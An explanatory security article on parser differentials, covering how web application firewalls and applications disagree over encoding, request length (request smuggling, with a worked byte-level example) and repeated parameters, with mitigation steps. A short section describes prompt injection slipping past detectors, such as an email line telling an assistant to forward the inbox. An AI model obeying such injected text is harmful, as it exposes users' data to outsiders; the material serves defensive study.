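# Parser differentials in web application firewalls and prompt-injection detectors

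## Why a filter and an application read the same input differently

A parser differential occurs when two programs extract different meanings from the same input. Security researchers study parser differentials because one program is often a filter that checks the input for signs of attack, and the other is the application that acts on it. When the two disagree, an attack can look harmless to the filter and still take effect in the application. Researchers have found parser differentials in web servers, certificates, email, PDF files and phone operating systems, and Ali and Smith trace examples back to 2000 in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. Web application firewalls, the filters that many websites place in front of their servers, are especially exposed because they read every request before the application reads it. Filters that screen text before it reaches a language model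 are in the same position.

### Requests, parsers and firewalls

When someone submits a form on a website, the browser sends the server a request in the format of HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. The first line names a method (GET to fetch something, POST to send data) and an address, which may carry parameters, pairs of a name and a value such as `id=7`. Headers follow, one to a line, with facts about the request such as its length. Some requests also have a body, which holds the data from the form in one of several formats. All of this arrives as one run of bytes. A parser, the part of a program that turns raw input into a structure the program can act on, has to determine where each parameter starts and stops and what its value is.

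The application then uses the values. For example, a shop's website might copy `id` into a query that fetches product 7 from its database. The query is a sink, the point where input takes effect. If the application pastes the value into the text of the query, a visitor can send database commands in place of a number and the database will run them. This is called SQL injection, after the language used for such queries. In cross-site scripting, the sink is a web page, where a visitor's browser runs the attacker's text as code.

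A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests and blocks those that look like attacks before they reach the application. Each of its rules has a field, an operator, a value and an action. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, a study of firewall parsing, give this example:

```
if url_parameter "user_input" contains "DROP TABLE"
then block
```

The rule's field is the parameter `user_input`, the operator is "contains", the value is an SQL command that deletes a table, and the action is to block. The firewall must find `user_input` in the request before it can compare anything, so the rule depends on correct parsing. Production rule sets are longer and rely heavily on regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and many vendors start from the open OWASP Core Rule Set. Bod (2026) explains in an article for the security company Quarkslab that some firewalls add up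 a score over several partial matches and block a request only when the total passes a threshold.

Firewalls also normalize text, or rewrite it into a standard form, before matching it against their rules. In *Another Brick off The Wall*, Argyros and Stais describe a firewall that converts a mixed-case script tag to lower case, then matches it against a rule for the lower-case tag. This is correct only if the application treats the original and the rewritten text as the same. Lower-casing is right for browsers, which ignore case in tag names, but would be wrong for a program that treats the two spellings as different.

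### The definition

Write x for the bytes of a request, F(x) for the meaning that the filter extracts from them, and A(x) for the meaning on which the application acts. Let S be the set of meanings that are safe for the application to act on. Suppose for now that the filter's rules are perfect, so that it forwards x exactly when F(x) is in S. A bypass is then any x for which

F(x) ∈ S and A(x) ∉ S.

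Every such x has F(x) ≠ A(x), because no reading can be both inside and outside S. With perfect rules, every bypass therefore requires a parser differential. A differential does not always produce a bypass, since two programs may differ over thousands of inputs while all the readings stay inside S. If F(x) is outside S and A(x) is inside, the filter blocks a harmless request.

"Meaning" is a looser term than formal theory uses, but a stricter one leaves out real cases. Ali and Smith start from a model in which two parsers accept the same input language but build different parse trees (the nested structures that parsers produce) for some valid input. Their survey includes cases that do not fit this model. In 2020 a security researcher found that several parsers in Apple's iOS accepted an invalid comment in XML, a tagged text format. One parser treated it as the start of a comment and skipped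 what followed, while another treated it as a complete comment and kept reading. In a flaw in the code-hosting software GitLab, the input was ordinary and the trees need not have differed. A front server rewrote every upload request that used the method PUT. The application behind it also obeyed a header that overrides the method, but the front server ignored that header, so a request could pass the front server under one method and take effect under another.

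### One character, encoded twice

Web addresses cannot contain every character directly, so browsers write some of them as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. The backslash becomes `%5c`. The percent sign itself becomes `%25`, and a backslash that someone has encoded twice is therefore `%255c`. Suppose the filter decodes once and the application decodes twice:

| | Filter | Application |
|---|---|---|
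| Input x | `%255c` | `%255c` |
| After the first decoding | `%5c` | `%5c` |
| After the second decoding | (does not decode again) | `\` |

The filter reads the encoded input as three ordinary characters, but the application reads it as a backslash. On a Windows server, two dots and a backslash mean "go up one folder". A filter that blocks this sequence will therefore let the encoded version through, and the application may then open a file outside the website's public folder.

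This happened in 2001 in IIS, Microsoft's web server. A posting on the Bugtraq mailing list worked through this same character. According to the advisory from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, IIS applied its security checks to the result of the first decoding and then used the result of the second. Both steps took place in one program, so a differential does not need two machines or two vendors.

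Making the filter decode twice as well would fix the problem for this application. In front of an application that decodes only once, however, the filter would raise false alarms, because that application would treat `%255c` as harmless text. An application that decodes three times would again be vulnerable to a longer encoding. The filter has to decode as many times as the application does, but the request does not indicate how many times that is. RFC 3986, the standard for web addresses, forbids decoding the same string more than once, but a programmer can break this rule without noticing when a framework decodes a value and the application's own code decodes it again.

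### Four things to disagree about

Ali and Smith sort differentials by root cause, such as programming bugs, ambiguous standards or differing canonical forms. Someone placing a filter will find it more useful to sort them by what the two programs disagree about, which gives four main types.

A filter and an application can disagree about where a message, or part of it, ends. Ali and Smith recount a case involving certificates, the signed files that websites use to prove their names to browsers. An attacker requested a certificate for a name made up of a bank's domain, a null byte (a character with the value zero) and the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority read the whole string as an address under the attacker's domain, but the browser treated the null byte as the end of the string and displayed the bank's domain. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with web requests. Two servers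 in a row may calculate a request's length differently, and request smuggling uses this to hide one request inside another.

Second, the filter and the application may decode characters differently, and double encoding is the simplest example. Zoom, the video-conferencing service, had a subtler case in 2022. It sent chat messages as XML, and an attacker could include a malformed character whose first byte indicated a three-byte sequence but whose next two bytes did not fit the pattern. One parser read those bytes as one character and another read them as three, so one message could become two by the time it reached the recipient.

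Parsers also differ in which value they return when a parameter is repeated. Ali and Smith give the example of a web address ending in `foo=1&foo=123`. The Go programming language's HTTP package returns the first value, 1, while the Python framework Django returns the last, 123. Neither behaviour is a bug, and both projects document theirs. The standard for JSON, a common data format, also leaves room for such differences, since it recommends unique names within an object but does not require them. Bod's article includes a table of frameworks that lists Django as keeping the first value, which contradicts the Django documentation that Ali and Smith cite. Anyone who set up a firewall from that table would have Django's rule backwards.

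Finally, the filter may inspect only part of what the application reads. Firewalls limit how much of a request body they examine, to save time and memory. Bod lists limits of 8 KB for Google's Cloud Armor (which an operator can raise to 64 KB), 128 KB for Cloudflare's rule engine and 100 MB for Fortinet's product. When x exceeds the limit, F(x) depends only on the first part of x, while A(x) may depend on all of it. This doesn't always matter, because some applications reject or cut off large bodies themselves. Pages that accept file uploads are harder to handle, because legitimate users need to send large files there and operators often raise the limit or exempt the page.

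### Where the idea comes from

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described the problem for network intrusion detection systems, which monitor copies of network traffic for attack patterns. Traffic travels in packets, which the receiving computer and the monitor each reassemble into a stream. In their example, the monitor searches for `phf`, a string that marked an attack on web servers. If the monitor accepts packets that the server discards, an attacker can put extra letters in those packets, so that the monitor reassembles a long nonsense word while the server receives `phf`. They called this insertion. In evasion, the monitor discards packets that the server accepts, so letters are missing from the monitor's copy. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but makes evasion worse.

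Some of these mismatches were bugs, such as a monitor that did not verify a checksum, but others would remain however carefully the monitor was written. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and their contents conflicted, Windows NT 4.0 kept the older data, while the Unix system 4.4BSD sometimes kept the newer. If one monitor watches a machine of each type and, in the notation above, A₁(x) ≠ A₂(x), no single F(x) equals both. The monitor therefore needs information about which system will receive the packet, and the packet does not carry it. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems and found all four vulnerable to each class of attack. Unlike these passive monitors, a WAF sits in the path of the traffic and can refuse or rewrite a doubtful request.

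Some years later a group around Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus proposed a theory they called language-theoretic security. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, the set of strings that a grammar generates, and the parser as a machine that recognizes that language. Their paper *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* argues that wherever components pass data to each other as bytes, security depends on the components' parsers performing equivalent computations. Whether anyone can check this depends on the format. For regular and deterministic context-free grammars, the simplest classes, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars generate the same language. For the more powerful classes, no general algorithm exists. A format in which the value of one element determines the structure of another part falls well outside the decidable classes, and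 the group's *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011) gives HTTP's `Content-Length` header as an example.

Sassaman and colleagues conclude that two handwritten parsers for a complicated format will most likely differ. For example, given one certificate with four names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted the second and third, and Firefox accepted any name at all. Sassaman and colleagues partly blame Postel's law, the old Internet maxim that a program should be liberal in what it accepts, because each programmer then has to choose a meaning for malformed input, and the choices differ. They have little hope for monitors either, because placing one in front of a weak program replaces the problem of validating input with the problem of matching two parsers, which they call "hardly an improvement in the long run".

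This advice goes further than the theorem. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate the same strings. It does not show that a particular firewall and a particular application differ, and it does not stop anyone from proving that a particular pair agree. Ali and Smith also point to a result that it is decidable whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings with the same parse trees, even for nondeterministic grammars. They expect the result to be messy to apply, since real parsers accept invalid input and programmers often scatter the parsing across the program. Better support for the pessimistic view is that researchers kept finding differences when they compared independent parsers for loosely specified formats.

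### When the filter reads correctly and has no rule

A real filter's rules do not match S exactly. They let through some other set of readings, R, which usually contains a few dangerous ones. If F(x) and A(x) are the same, and that reading lies in R but outside S, the attack succeeds even though the filter parsed the input correctly. Argyros and Stais count weak rules among the fundamental reasons why bypasses exist. They wrote a grammar of attacks, used an algorithm to learn a model of each firewall by sending it queries, and searched the grammar for attacks that the model let through. One of these, an always-true login condition written as a nested database query, got past ModSecurity's then-current Core Rule Set and three other filters. It contained no odd encoding or duplicate parameter, so stopping it takes a better rule rather than a better parser.

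Some bypasses can be classed either as a missing rule or as a misreading of the input. The filter PHPIDS had a rule that looked only for double quotation marks, which was enough because PHPIDS first converted every quotation mark to a double one. The developers of another filter, Expose, copied the rule without that step, so the same attack with single quotation marks got through. A tester who sees only that a request passed cannot tell which kind of failure let it through.

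### Detectors and language models

The same arrangement occurs with language models. A program called a tokenizer splits the model's input into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The operator's instructions and outside text, such as an email that the model is to summarize, reach the model in one sequence of tokens. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them, such as a line in the email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox. One defence is a detector, a separate classifier that screens the text before the model receives it. The detector may have its own tokenizer, length limit and treatment of unusual characters, so the detector and the model are also two readers, F and A, of one input. A(x) is harder to define here because a language model has no grammar and builds no parse tree that anyone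 could compare with the detector's reading. When an injection gets through, the detector may have received different input than the model did, or it may have received the same text and classified it wrongly. The firewall's history applies directly only in the first case.

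## Making every server agree where a request ends

A firewall inspects requests one at a time, so it first has to find where each one ends. HTTP/1.1, which many servers still use to communicate with each other, has no end-of-request marker and offers more than one way to calculate where a request ends. Request smuggling, also called a desync, exploits cases where the firewall and the server behind it get different results. Researchers have repeatedly found new forms of it since 2005 as vendors fixed earlier ones.

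### How a server finds the end

A large website usually has several servers in a row. The front end, which often runs a firewall, receives visitors' requests and forwards them to the back end, which runs the application. Opening a new connection for every request is slow, so the front end keeps a few connections open and sends many visitors' requests down each one, one straight after another. The current HTTP/1.1 standard, the IETF's *RFC 9112* (2022), makes such persistent connections the default.

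The back end has to split this stream of bytes into separate requests again. An empty line marks the end of the headers. HTTP/1.1 has two ways to show where the body ends. A `Content-Length` header gives the body's length in bytes. A `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` header means the body arrives in chunks, each preceded by a line giving its size, and ends with a chunk of size zero. Senders use chunks when they start sending before they know the total length. A request with neither header has no body.

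Some early programs sent both `Transfer-Encoding` and `Content-Length`, using the chunks to delimit the message and the `Content-Length` as an estimate for drawing a progress bar. For this reason, the standard lets `Transfer-Encoding` override `Content-Length` rather than treating the two headers as incompatible. Senders must no longer combine them, but a server that receives both may still process the request.

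HTTP/1.1 requests carry no identifying number, so the front end matches responses to requests only by their order. If the back end sends an extra response, every later visitor on that connection may receive a page meant for someone else.

### Thirteen bytes, read twice

PortSwigger's *HTTP request smuggling*, a tutorial from a company that sells tools for testing websites, gives the textbook example. A POST request for the address `/` has both a `Content-Length` of 13 and a `Transfer-Encoding` of `chunked`, and its body looks like this:

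```
0

SMUGGLED
```

Every line break consists of two invisible characters, a carriage return (CR) and a line feed (LF), and both count towards the length. Suppose that the front end uses `Content-Length` and the back end uses `Transfer-Encoding`. They read the thirteen bytes after the headers as follows:

| Bytes | Content | Front end | Back end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0` | body | next chunk has size zero |
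| 2–3 | CR LF | body | end of the size line |
| 4–5 | CR LF | body | end of the request |
| 6–13 | `SMUGGLED` | body, which ends here | start of the next request |

The front end forwards all thirteen bytes as part of one request. The back end ends the request at the fifth byte, answers it, and keeps the other eight bytes in its buffer, where they become the start of the next request. If the next visitor's request starts with `GET /account HTTP/1.1`, the back end reads `SMUGGLEDGET /account HTTP/1.1` and returns an error, because no such method exists.

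A real attacker replaces `SMUGGLED` with the opening lines of a request and leaves the last header unfinished. The visitor's first line then becomes part of that header's value. The visitor's remaining headers follow, including the login cookie, so the back end processes a request for an address the attacker chose as if the visitor had sent it. The visitor receives the response. If the front end has a cache, it may store that response and serve it to everyone who requests the same page.

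Suppose the firewall blocks any request for `/admin`, the address the attacker has hidden. The firewall parses the attacker's message as a POST to `/` with some text in the body, and the visitor's message as a GET for `/account`, so it lets both through. Only the back end parses the hidden text as a request for `/admin`, so the firewall's rule never applies. Some firewalls search bodies for text that resembles a request, but the resemblance doesn't prove an attack, because the same text would be harmless if the back end counted all thirteen bytes.

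### A rule for conflicting headers

Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin described the attack in *HTTP Request Smuggling*, a 2005 paper from the security company Watchfire. In *HTTP Desync Attacks* (2019), James Kettle illustrates what he calls the classic approach with a request that has two `Content-Length` headers, 6 and 5, and the six-byte body `12345G`. The front end forwards all six bytes but the back end reads only five, so the leftover `G` turns the next visitor's `POST` into `GPOST`.

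RFC 7230, the HTTP/1.1 standard of June 2014, required servers to reject a request whose `Content-Length` headers gave different values. Like earlier versions of the standard, it gave `Transfer-Encoding` precedence over `Content-Length`. According to its text, as quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), a server cannot reliably determine the length of a request whose last transfer coding is not `chunked`. Readers still disagreed about what the standard allowed. In a 2017 thread on the IETF's HTTP mailing list, *Sections 3.3.2 and 3.3.3 allow bogus Content-Length?*, Adrien de Croy reported a dispute with someone who thought it allowed any number in `Content-Length`, whatever the size of the body.

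Programmers adopted the rules slowly. *http* (Eric Wong, 2020), a patch for the Ruby web server Unicorn, gave `Transfer-Encoding` precedence over `Content-Length` almost six years after RFC 7230 restated that rule. *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding* (Maxim Dounin, 2021) made the widely used web server nginx stricter than the standard. Nginx now rejects any request with both headers, because Dounin expected to see such requests only in smuggling attempts.

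In 2021 Mark Nottingham told the IETF's HTTP working group that researchers had found a deployment open to request smuggling although its servers followed the specification closely. The draft standard stated that a request with both `Content-Length` and `Transfer-Encoding` headers "ought to be handled as an error", and he asked whether to strengthen "ought". The final version, RFC 9112, kept the word. It does, however, require a server that accepts such a request to close the connection after responding, which discards any leftover bytes. A proxy must remove the `Content-Length` header before forwarding the request.

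Software still fails these tests. A 2026 patch on MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, makes a Perl web server reject requests that contain both `Transfer-Encoding` and `Content-Length`. Another patch, from the Linux company SUSE, makes the libsoup library check `Transfer-Encoding` first. Mondoo's *GHSA-xxqh-mfjm-7mv9* describes a flaw in Netty, a Java networking library that removed the conflicting `Content-Length` from HTTP/1.1 messages but left it in HTTP/1.0 messages. If a downstream server uses the remaining `Content-Length`, it and Netty will find different ends to the same request.

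### Headers that only one server recognizes

Kettle, who directs research at PortSwigger, revived the subject in 2019 by showing that two servers could both obey the precedence rule and still disagree, because each applies the rule only to the headers it recognizes. If an attacker puts a space between `Transfer-Encoding` and its colon, one server may ignore the space and read the body in chunks, while another treats the line as an unknown header and uses `Content-Length`. RFC 9112 requires servers to reject a request with such a space because of past vulnerabilities. In his 2025 paper *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, Kettle recalls that the method let him compromise PayPal's login page twice.

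Vendors responded by tightening their parsers and adding firewall rules. According to Kettle, many firewalls now use regular expressions to block malformed `Transfer-Encoding` headers and bodies that appear to contain requests. These rules also block the standard probes that testers send, so a vulnerable site can pass a test even though a slightly altered probe may get through. The rules make it harder to deliver some of the requests that trigger the disagreement between the two servers, but they don't resolve it.

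Kettle labels each request-smuggling variant by how the front end determines a request's length, then how the back end does. CL stands for `Content-Length`, TE for `Transfer-Encoding`, 0 for a body the server treats as empty, and H2 for HTTP/2's built-in length. In the textbook example, CL.TE, the front end uses `Content-Length` and the back end uses `Transfer-Encoding`.

### HTTP/2 in front, HTTP/1.1 behind

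HTTP/2, the next version of the protocol, splits each message into binary frames, so servers do not have to work out a length from text. Each frame begins with a fixed-size header that gives the frame's length and the number of the stream it belongs to. A stream is one request and its response, so the number ties each response to its request. Every server reads the length from the same position, and a flag marks the last frame of a message.

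This protection covers only the connections that use HTTP/2. Many front ends speak HTTP/2 with browsers and then rewrite each request as HTTP/1.1 for the back end, a practice called downgrading. In 2021 Kettle showed how to attack the rewriting. An HTTP/2 request can include a `content-length` header, although the frames make it redundant. If the frames hold 30 bytes of body but the header gives a length of 0, and the front end copies the header without checking it, the back end treats those 30 bytes as the next request. A `Transfer-Encoding` header that survives the rewriting can cause the same problem.

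CERT/CC advised operators to install updates that make proxies reject malformed HTTP/2 messages, and to block HTTP/2 on proxies that do not support it. A front end that checks the header against the frames prevents this attack, but the HTTP/1.1 connection behind it still has its old ambiguities. Kettle considers downgrading more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it adds another measure of length that servers can disagree about.

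The variants of 2022 relied on servers that ignored `Content-Length` on certain pages. If the front end counts the body, it and the server disagree about where the request ends (CL.0, or H2.0 where the front end uses HTTP/2). Kettle's *Browser-Powered Desync Attacks* showed that one variant did not need a proxy. The server answers an ordinary request but leaves the request's body unread in the stream. A malicious website can make a visitor's browser send that request, and the leftover body then corrupts the browser's next request on the connection. Because the browser takes the place of the front end, the attack also works against single servers and against internal networks that only the victim's computer can reach. RFC 9112 requires a server to read the whole body or close the connection, and a server that does so is not vulnerable. PortSwigger's campaign site, *HTTP/1 Must Die*, describes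 such flaws as relatively rare.

### Zero lengths and the `Expect` header

Other researchers added variants in 2024 and early 2025. In one, which relies on the optional extensions after a chunk's size, both servers read chunks and still disagree about where the request ends. Kettle's 2025 paper covers 0.CL, a case that researchers had widely considered harmless. In 0.CL, the front end fails to recognize a malformed `Content-Length` header and takes the body to be empty, while the back end recognizes the header. The front end forwards only the headers and waits for a response, and the back end waits for the body, until one of them times out and closes the connection.

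Kettle escaped this deadlock by requesting pages to which the back end responds before the body arrives. Microsoft's IIS responds early when asked for a file name that Windows reserves. The connection stays open, and the back end takes the first bytes of the next request as the overdue body. An attacker who sends that next request can write it so that the rest is itself a smuggling request, which affects a real visitor. Kettle's team found about ten simple cases on websites that pay for reports of flaws. Many of the affected sites used the same cloud firewall, which he does not name. A firewall is one more server that has to find the end of each request, and PortSwigger reports seeing firewalls introduce the flaw into otherwise safe systems.

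The other new class uses `Expect: 100-continue`, an old way of saving bandwidth. The client sends the headers and waits for the server's permission before sending the body. A proxy in the middle has to track whether permission has arrived and whether a body is still due. Some get this wrong, and then one server treats the data as a body while the other treats it as a new request. Kettle and a team of independent bounty hunters found this on many sites, using both malformed and valid `Expect` headers.

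The main cases from the paper are these:

| Where | Cause | Exposure | Bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | HTTP/1.1 between its own servers | over 24 million websites | $7,000 |
| Netlify | valid `Expect` header | responses from sites across its delivery network | none |
| Akamai | malformed `Expect` header | many customers, including a LastPass login domain | $221,000 in 74 payments, plus $9,000 to Kettle |
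| T-Mobile | valid `Expect` header | a staging site | $12,000 |
| GitLab | malformed `Expect` header | attachments to reports of security flaws | $7,000 |

Wannes Verwimp and Kettle discovered the Cloudflare flaw by accident. Verwimp had found what looked like a flaw in one website, but his attack was redirecting people who were visiting unrelated sites, including banks. Kettle noticed that Cloudflare's cache was answering the attack request, so the request never reached the website's own server. When he made the request bypass the cache, the attack stopped working. The servers that disagreed were inside Cloudflare's network, so no customer could have seen or fixed the problem. Cloudflare patched the flaw within hours and published an account of it.

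PortSwigger has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security-testing software and its campaign recommends its own free scanner. There is also outside evidence for the flaws. Cloudflare changed its systems, as did Akamai, 65 days after Kettle contacted it, and dozens of companies paid for reports. Kettle's figure of 24 million counts exposed websites, not compromised ones. He put total bounties at about $276,000. A few weeks later Tom Stacey (2025), in *How to join the desync endgame*, a guest article on PortSwigger's site, put the total at over $350,000. Bounties can understate or overstate severity. Netlify paid nothing because it considered its customers' websites out of scope, while T-Mobile paid $12,000 for a site that was not in production.

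In August 2026, *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) described an automated system that generated odd requests from fragments of the standards and tried them on 30,000 websites whose owners allow such tests. At one point Kettle had about 700 vulnerable targets, a little over 2 percent. Organizations that allow such tests probably take more care over security than most, so the figure is weak evidence about the web as a whole.

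One kind of request worked on more than 200 of the sites, including an American bank's. It carried a content type meant for responses, where a server uses it to return several pieces of a file. Kettle attributes this to servers parsing requests and responses with the same code, and so applying a rule for one to the other. The standard requires a server to reject repeated `Content-Length` headers with different values but lets it accept several that agree, and some servers treated two matching headers as a length of zero. One bank's public systems had this fault, which the bank traced to a misconfigured Citrix NetScaler. Other flaws were in F5's BIG-IP and in Apache Traffic Server, whose developers have since patched theirs.

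### Retire HTTP/1.1 or parse it strictly

Kettle accepts that all these attacks rely on a bug in some implementation, but he blames the protocol because it separates requests so weakly that a tiny bug can expose every visitor on a shared connection. Proxying also makes HTTP/1.1 much harder to implement than it looks. A response to a HEAD request has no body, even if its headers give a length, so a proxy must remember the request to find the end of the response. One response may have several blocks of headers, and it may arrive before the client has finished sending the request. Kettle's remedy is upstream HTTP/2, which extends HTTP/2 to the connections behind the front end.

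In *What about http 1 must die?*, a thread on the Squid proxy's mailing list, one contributor argues that obeying the existing standard closes a number of the issues in Kettle's paper. His main example is a header that continues on a second line, an obsolete form that RFC 9112 requires servers to reject or rewrite on one line. Kettle's paper partly supports him, since several of its attacks hide a header from one server by splitting it across lines, and a strict front end would have stopped those attacks.

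Rejecting malformed requests does not help in T-Mobile's and Netlify's cases, where the `Expect` header was valid and Kettle suspects that the front end mishandled what followed. Nor does it help against two matching `Content-Length` headers if a server wrongly reads them as zero. A defender of HTTP/1.1 can answer that these bugs also violate the standard and will disappear as vendors fix them. The disagreement is then about whether vendors can ever find them all. New variants have kept appearing for twenty years, which is evidence that they can't, but researchers have been looking hard only since 2019, and closer scrutiny naturally turns up more bugs.

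Vendors also leave strict options switched off. Amazon's Application Load Balancer misses a malformed header that a Microsoft IIS server behind it reads. When Kettle reported this, Amazon already knew and had decided against a patch because it would break old clients that send malformed requests. Customers can fix the problem by changing two settings, if they know the settings exist.

HTTP/2 has drawbacks too. Kettle concedes that it is considerably more complex, and that implementations have had their own flaws, mostly ones that let an attacker overload a server. F5 DevCentral's *The State Of HTTP/2 With F5 LTM*, an article on the community site of the load-balancer maker F5, calls smuggling "almost impossible" with HTTP/2 on both sides of the proxy and explains how to configure this. In the replies, one practitioner says they hardly ever see such a configuration and suspects that the long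 list of known issues is the reason. Another names a bug that, in his experience, makes it almost unusable in many environments. These are a few users of one vendor's product, but Stacey, who supports Kettle's campaign, also expects HTTP/1.1 to last for some time because delivery networks, proxies and cloud providers all have much to change.

If the front end opens a new back-end connection for each request, leftover bytes have no other visitor's request to attach to. In *HTTP/1.1's Limitations*, written for F5, Golubenko and Greenberg (2025) discuss Kettle's paper. One reader concluded from their discussion that F5's customers should disable OneConnect, the company's feature for reusing connections. PortSwigger agrees that disabling connection reuse greatly reduces the threat, though it also makes requests somewhat slower.

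It protects other visitors better than it protects the filter's rules, because an attacker can still hide a request on their own connection, and the back end may carry it out before the connection closes. Under RFC 9112, a server that receives a request with the header `Connection: close` must not process any further requests on that connection. This is a partial fix that works if the front end adds the header to the requests it forwards and the back end obeys it.

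For anyone who depends on a firewall's rules, upstream HTTP/2 is the stronger choice where both servers support it well, because it removes the calculation they could disagree on. Strict parsing is useful either way. On a hop that must stay on HTTP/1.1, it works best with a limit on connection reuse, because strict parsing guards against malformed requests and the limit reduces the damage from an undiscovered disagreement.

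### Going through the hops

An operator can work through a site in this order.

1. List every server that handles a request between the visitor and the application, including the delivery network, the firewall, the load balancer and any web server in front of the application's framework. Ask providers about hops inside their networks. In 2025 Cloudflare could send HTTP/2 to a customer's server while still using HTTP/1 internally.

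2. Beside each hop, note which protocol it uses, whether one connection carries requests from different visitors, and whether the server before it rewrites HTTP/2 as HTTP/1.1. The hop between browser and front end can usually stay on HTTP/1.1, because visitors rarely share a connection there.

3. Upgrade the shared hops where both ends support HTTP/2, then check the back end's logs to confirm that requests arrive that way. In August 2025 Kettle listed HAProxy, F5 BIG-IP, Google Cloud, Imperva and Cloudflare as able to use it towards the back end, with experimental support in Apache. He listed nginx, Akamai, CloudFront and Fastly as unable. Such a list dates quickly, so check the vendor's current documentation.

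4. Isolate hops that cannot change and whose back end is fragile or valuable. Turn off connection reuse there, and measure the effect on speed. Kettle advises against putting web-based VPN servers behind any proxy, since their HTTP parsing is often poor.

5. Make the remaining HTTP/1.1 hops strict on both sides. Turn on every option for validating and normalizing requests, and reject requests with both length headers. On Amazon's load balancer, enable `routing.http.drop_invalid_header_fields.enabled` and set `routing.http.desync_mitigation_mode` to `strictest`. After the 2026 findings, PortSwigger added two measures: accept only the methods that the application needs, and allow a body only with POST and any similar method in use. Y-Security's *Testing for HTTP Request Smuggling* (2026) also recommends closing back-end connections after a parsing error and disabling h2c, the unencrypted form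 of HTTP/2, where nothing requires it.

6. Scan the site again after each change and at regular intervals, with a tool that searches for disagreements between servers as well as for known attacks. Stacey tells testers to assume that a smuggling flaw which someone has patched will come back with a slightly different header. If the only fix was a new firewall rule, keep the hop on the list.

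## Making the firewall and the application agree on a value

Even when the firewall and the application agree where a request ends, they still have to agree on what each field contains. Each turns the request's bytes into a value in several steps, usually with its own code, and a difference at any step can give the application a value that the firewall never checked.

### Five steps from bytes to a value

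Take an address that ends in `name=Zo%C3%AB&id=7`. A program typically recovers the name like this:

| Step | Result for `name` | What two programs may do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into fields | `Zo%C3%AB` | accept different separators, or treat `name` and `Name` as the same field |
| Pick an occurrence | the only one | take the first, the last or all of them |
| Decode | the bytes `5A 6F C3 AB` | decode more often, or in another order |
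| Convert bytes to characters | `Zoë` in UTF-8, `ZoÃ«` in the older Windows-1252 set | assume different character sets |
| Normalize | `ë` as one character, or as `e` plus two dots | choose different forms, or skip the step |

Bodies in multipart, JSON or XML format have their own rules for splitting, and so their own disagreements.

A firewall and an application can split even a plain URL into different fields, or compare its parameter names differently. Balduzzi, Torrano Gimenez and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Discovery of Parameter Pollution Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, describe two separators, the ampersand and the semicolon. Given `a=1;b=2`, an application that accepts both finds two fields, but a firewall that splits only at ampersands finds one field, `a`, with the value `1;b=2`, and never applies its rule about `b`. Mendes (2025), in *Bypassing WAFs for Fun and JS Injection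 with Parameter Pollution*, reports that an automated tool from the security company Ethiack found a server that ignored case in parameter names. If a firewall in front of such a server compares names exactly, its rule for `user_input` will miss `User_Input`.

The same parameter name can also arrive in the URL, the request body or a cookie. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend that an application accept each parameter only from its expected source. Otherwise a value in the URL may override one in the body, and a firewall rule that checks only one of them will miss a value in the other.

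Splitting into fields has to come before decoding. In `shop=A%26B`, the `%26` is an encoded ampersand, which a browser produces when a user types `A&B` into a form. A program that splits first gets one field with the value `A&B`. A program that decodes first gets `shop=A&B`, then splits it into `shop` with the value `A` and an extra field called `B`.

### When a parameter appears twice

In May 2009 Luca Carettoni and Stefano di Paola presented this problem at a conference in Poland under the name HTTP parameter pollution. Minded Security's *Http Parameter Pollution a new web attack category* (2009) defines it as overriding or adding parameters by injecting the characters that separate them, and lists bypassing firewall rules as one consequence. Di Paola and Carettoni had found such flaws in Yahoo Mail Classic, Ask.com and some scripts of Google's Search Appliance.

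Balduzzi and colleagues explain the attack with an online election. The voting page takes a parameter `poll_id` and copies it into one link per candidate. An attacker sends a voter a link in which `poll_id` is `4568%26candidate%3Dgreen`. The page decodes this to `4568&candidate=green` and pastes it into every link without encoding it again. The link for Mr. White now contains `candidate=green` followed by `candidate=white`. The page that counts the votes takes the first value, so every link is a vote for Mrs. Green. A firewall that searches for database commands or script tags would not block these requests, because they contain neither. The fix is for the application to encode a value again whenever it puts one into a link.

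The attack also depends on which value the counting page takes. No standard specifies this, and Minded Security's *http parameter pollution faqs* (2009) describes no behaviour as right or wrong in itself. The table covers a request ending in `id=1&id=2` and draws on tests by Balduzzi and colleagues and lists by Mendes and Bod. The entries for Django and Go's `Get` come from the documentation that Ali and Smith cite.

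| Technology | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| PHP on Apache | `2` |
| Django | `2` |
| JSP on Tomcat, `getParameter` | `1` |
| Perl CGI on Apache | `1` |
| Flask | `1` |
| Go `net/http`, `Get` | `1` |
| Go `net/http`, `Query()["id"]` | a list of `1` and `2` |
| ASP and ASP.NET | `1,2` |
| Node.js | `1,2` |

Node.js returns a list, which becomes `1,2` when the program treats it as text. Go appears twice because the result depends on which function the programmer called, so knowing the framework is not always enough to predict the value.

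If a request to a shop repeats the product parameter with the values `1` and `2`, PHP shows product 2 and Tomcat shows product 1. A firewall that checks only the first value therefore misses the one PHP uses. Checking every value separately solves this for PHP and Tomcat, since each uses one of the checked values. ASP.NET instead joins the values into `1,2`, a string the firewall never compared with any rule. Here the shop would probably return an error, because `1,2` is not a product number, but other values that are harmless separately can be harmful when joined.

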